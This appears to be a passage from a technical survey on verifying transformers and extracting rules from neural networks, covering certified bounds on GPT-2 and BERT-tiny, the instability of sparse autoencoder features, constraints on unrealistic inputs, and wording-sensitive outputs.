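An earlier verifier always used the same one of these two bounds. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) blend the two and tune the blend for each product. They tested sentiment classifiers with up to six layers and varied the embedding of one word (the list of numbers that represents it inside the network). In some six-layer cases, they could verify regions 3.6 times as large as before. On one data set, the average time for six-layer models rose from 11 to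 974 seconds. The method is sound but incomplete, so a failed check may be a false alarm.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, checked larger networks, letting the embeddings of all tokens vary at once:

| Network | Change allowed per number | Property | Passed | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 0.002 | the sentiment label stays the same | 95% | 0.7 s |
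| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.002 | the top next token stays ahead of the 19 runners-up | 90% | about 18 s |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.002 | the top next token stays ahead of the whole vocabulary | 40% | not given |
| GPT-2 medium, 355 million parameters | 0.0005 | attention in the second layer stays on the same token | 41% | about 45 min |

These results are weaker than a verifier's proofs. For checks that pass through several layers, Zhang and colleagues estimate one error term from samples and multiply it by a safety factor. They searched for counterexamples in 450 cases and found none.

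The regions are also so small that each contains only one text a person could type, since a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the way to the nearest different token. A yes to such a subset query therefore gives no more information about real texts than a membership query about the original sentence. On the first layer of BERT-tiny, Zhang and colleagues also checked regions up to 3,500 times as wide, spanned by five paraphrases.

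Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, changed a model to make it easier to check. The task was to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Somani started from a network the size of GPT-2, removed its normalization layers and replaced selected attention heads with short programs. This left a path with three connections, which a solver verified for 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. The solver handled the prompts one by one, so its checks on the choice of quotation mark amount to 1,280 membership queries in exact arithmetic. A separate check covered a region of small changes to the final activations. The proofs apply to the rebuilt model rather than the original. On a similar task with brackets, an exact description needed all 144 attention heads.

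Most other proofs concern much smaller transformers. The vision transformers in the 2026 competition have two or three layers, simplified normalization and an accuracy of about 60%. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) tightens the bounds on one step of attention and raises the share of proved cases from 20% to 78% on a small model for digit images, but only from 3% to 13% on a version with ten classes. Nearly all of this work concerns small changes to one input. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025), which proposes a framework for proving fairness properties, is an exception.

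### Pixels, tokens and hidden features

Checking a region is of little use if its description means nothing to the reader. In a medical table, a condition such as "age above 60" expresses a concept, but a range of values for one pixel does not, because an object can appear anywhere in an image.

Suppose an image shows a white vertical bar, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, on a black background. Moving the bar one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels black and 20 white. A box that contains both images must let all 40 pixels vary freely, so it contains 2⁴⁰ black-and-white images, or about 1.1 trillion. The rule was meant to cover only two of them. If the network assigns a different class to any of the others, the rule is invalid.

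Conditions on tokens have a similar problem. The condition "the fifth token is *not*" no longer holds if someone adds a word at the beginning of the text, even if the text's meaning is the same.

Stating rules over hidden features can bring them closer to concepts. The unit-by-unit methods of the 1990s did this, assuming that each hidden unit represents something meaningful. Craven compared one such method with Trepan on the same networks for English syllable stress. The unit-by-unit rules contained 662 references to features on average, compared with 72 for Trepan's trees, which had slightly higher fidelity.

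For language models, researchers now often use a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a short list of active features, each with a label such as "pathogen". A rule could then be "if the pathogen feature is active, the model refuses". Such a rule is easy to read, but as with Prophecy's rules about hidden units, only someone who runs the model can tell whether it applies. The label may also be misleading, because another language model usually writes it by summarizing the texts that activate the feature.

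*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tested how stable such features are by rewording sentences and comparing the 20 most active features before and after. The tests covered five families of language models and two kinds of feature network. After one word was replaced with a synonym, about 11 to 18 of the 20 features remained, depending on the model. After another language model rephrased the whole sentence, about 5 to 14 remained. In one example, a slight rewording turned features about growing a pathogen into features about workplace culture. A rule about the pathogen feature would no longer apply to the reworded request, even though the request still meant the same thing.

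Ladner and Althoff also used a verifier to bound the difference between a layer's activations and the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. Retraining the autoencoder for one GPT-2 layer reduced the proved bound by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 features could be proved to stay active under rewording. They checked each layer separately, using a region built from observed activations, because verifiers can't yet handle the full model.

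### Inputs that never occur

Both kinds of query can give misleading results when they include unrealistic inputs. Suppose a network rates a patient high-risk when 2s − d is above 140, where s is the upper blood pressure reading and d is the lower one. The candidate rule is "if s is at least 150, the patient is high-risk", and d can take any value from 40 to 200.

A region check rejects this rule because the result is only 100 at s = 150 and d = 200, but no real patient has a lower reading above the upper one. An extraction method that accepts this exception must narrow the rule to s above 170. Sampling has the same problem. If s is 150 and d varies independently and uniformly, a quarter of the labels are exceptions, none of which could come from a correct measurement.

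Adding the constraint d ≤ s fixes this for a region check. Then 2s − d is at least s, and the rule holds for every s above 140. VIA accepts such linear constraints. The competition's original query format couldn't express them, which was one of the gaps that led to a new version in 2026.

Someone has to know and write down each constraint, and a constraint that is too strict hides real exceptions. For example, if a clerk enters the two readings in the wrong order, the network receives an input with d above s, which the proof does not cover.

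For membership queries, the remedy described earlier is to draw inputs from a model of how the features depend on each other. If that model leaves out rare inputs that do occur, however, the queries will miss the exceptions that apply to those inputs.

Nobody can write down constraints that separate photographs from noise, so two benchmarks in the verification competition use an image generator instead. In one, a controller network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The generator creates each image from four numbers: the distance from the centre line, the heading, and two values for other visual differences. The verifier treats the generator and the controller as one network, so a rule can refer to the aircraft's position instead of pixels.

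This makes the conditions readable and excludes most meaningless images. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so if it never learned to draw snow, the rule is untested in snow. The generator may also produce unrealistic images, and its layers add to the computation needed for verification. In the other benchmark, on road scenes, the combined networks have up to 68 million parameters.

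### Answers that vary between runs and with wording

As mentioned for *RUBEN*, a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose it gives its usual answer 90% of the time, and an extraction method needs 30 labels to find one rule. There is only a 4% chance that all 30 labels are the usual answer. One wrong label can make the condition-dropping loop remove a test that the rule needs.

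Asking each question 11 times and taking the majority answer reduces the error per label to about 0.03%, if the runs are independent. This takes 330 queries for 30 labels, and all 30 are then right 99% of the time. No repetition is necessary if the model outputs its probabilities, as in the Horn rule experiment. A region check doesn't need repetition either, because it analyzes the calculation that comes before any random choice.

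Repeating a query doesn't help when the answer depends on its wording. In Ladner and Althoff's tests, replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21% of cases. A rule meant to hold for every wording has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing the 59-label test if 21% of wordings are exceptions.

The 21% figure includes any change of token, so a broad class such as "positive review" should change less often. But even a low rate makes extraction unreliable. If 2% of wordings are exceptions to a rule, it passes the test 30% of the time, and two independent runs disagree about it 42% of the time.

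One solution is to treat the wording as another feature. With ten templates instead of one, the 660 sentences in the Horn rule experiment would become 6,600, which is still few enough to label completely. The resulting rules would hold for those ten templates but might not hold for others.

A region check can cover far more wordings at once. Xie and Alanwar enclose the embeddings of a word and up to eight synonyms in a box. For ten words with eight synonyms each, the boxes cover about 3.5 billion combinations, too many to label one by one. But the boxes also contain points that match no word, and the check can fail because of one of those points.
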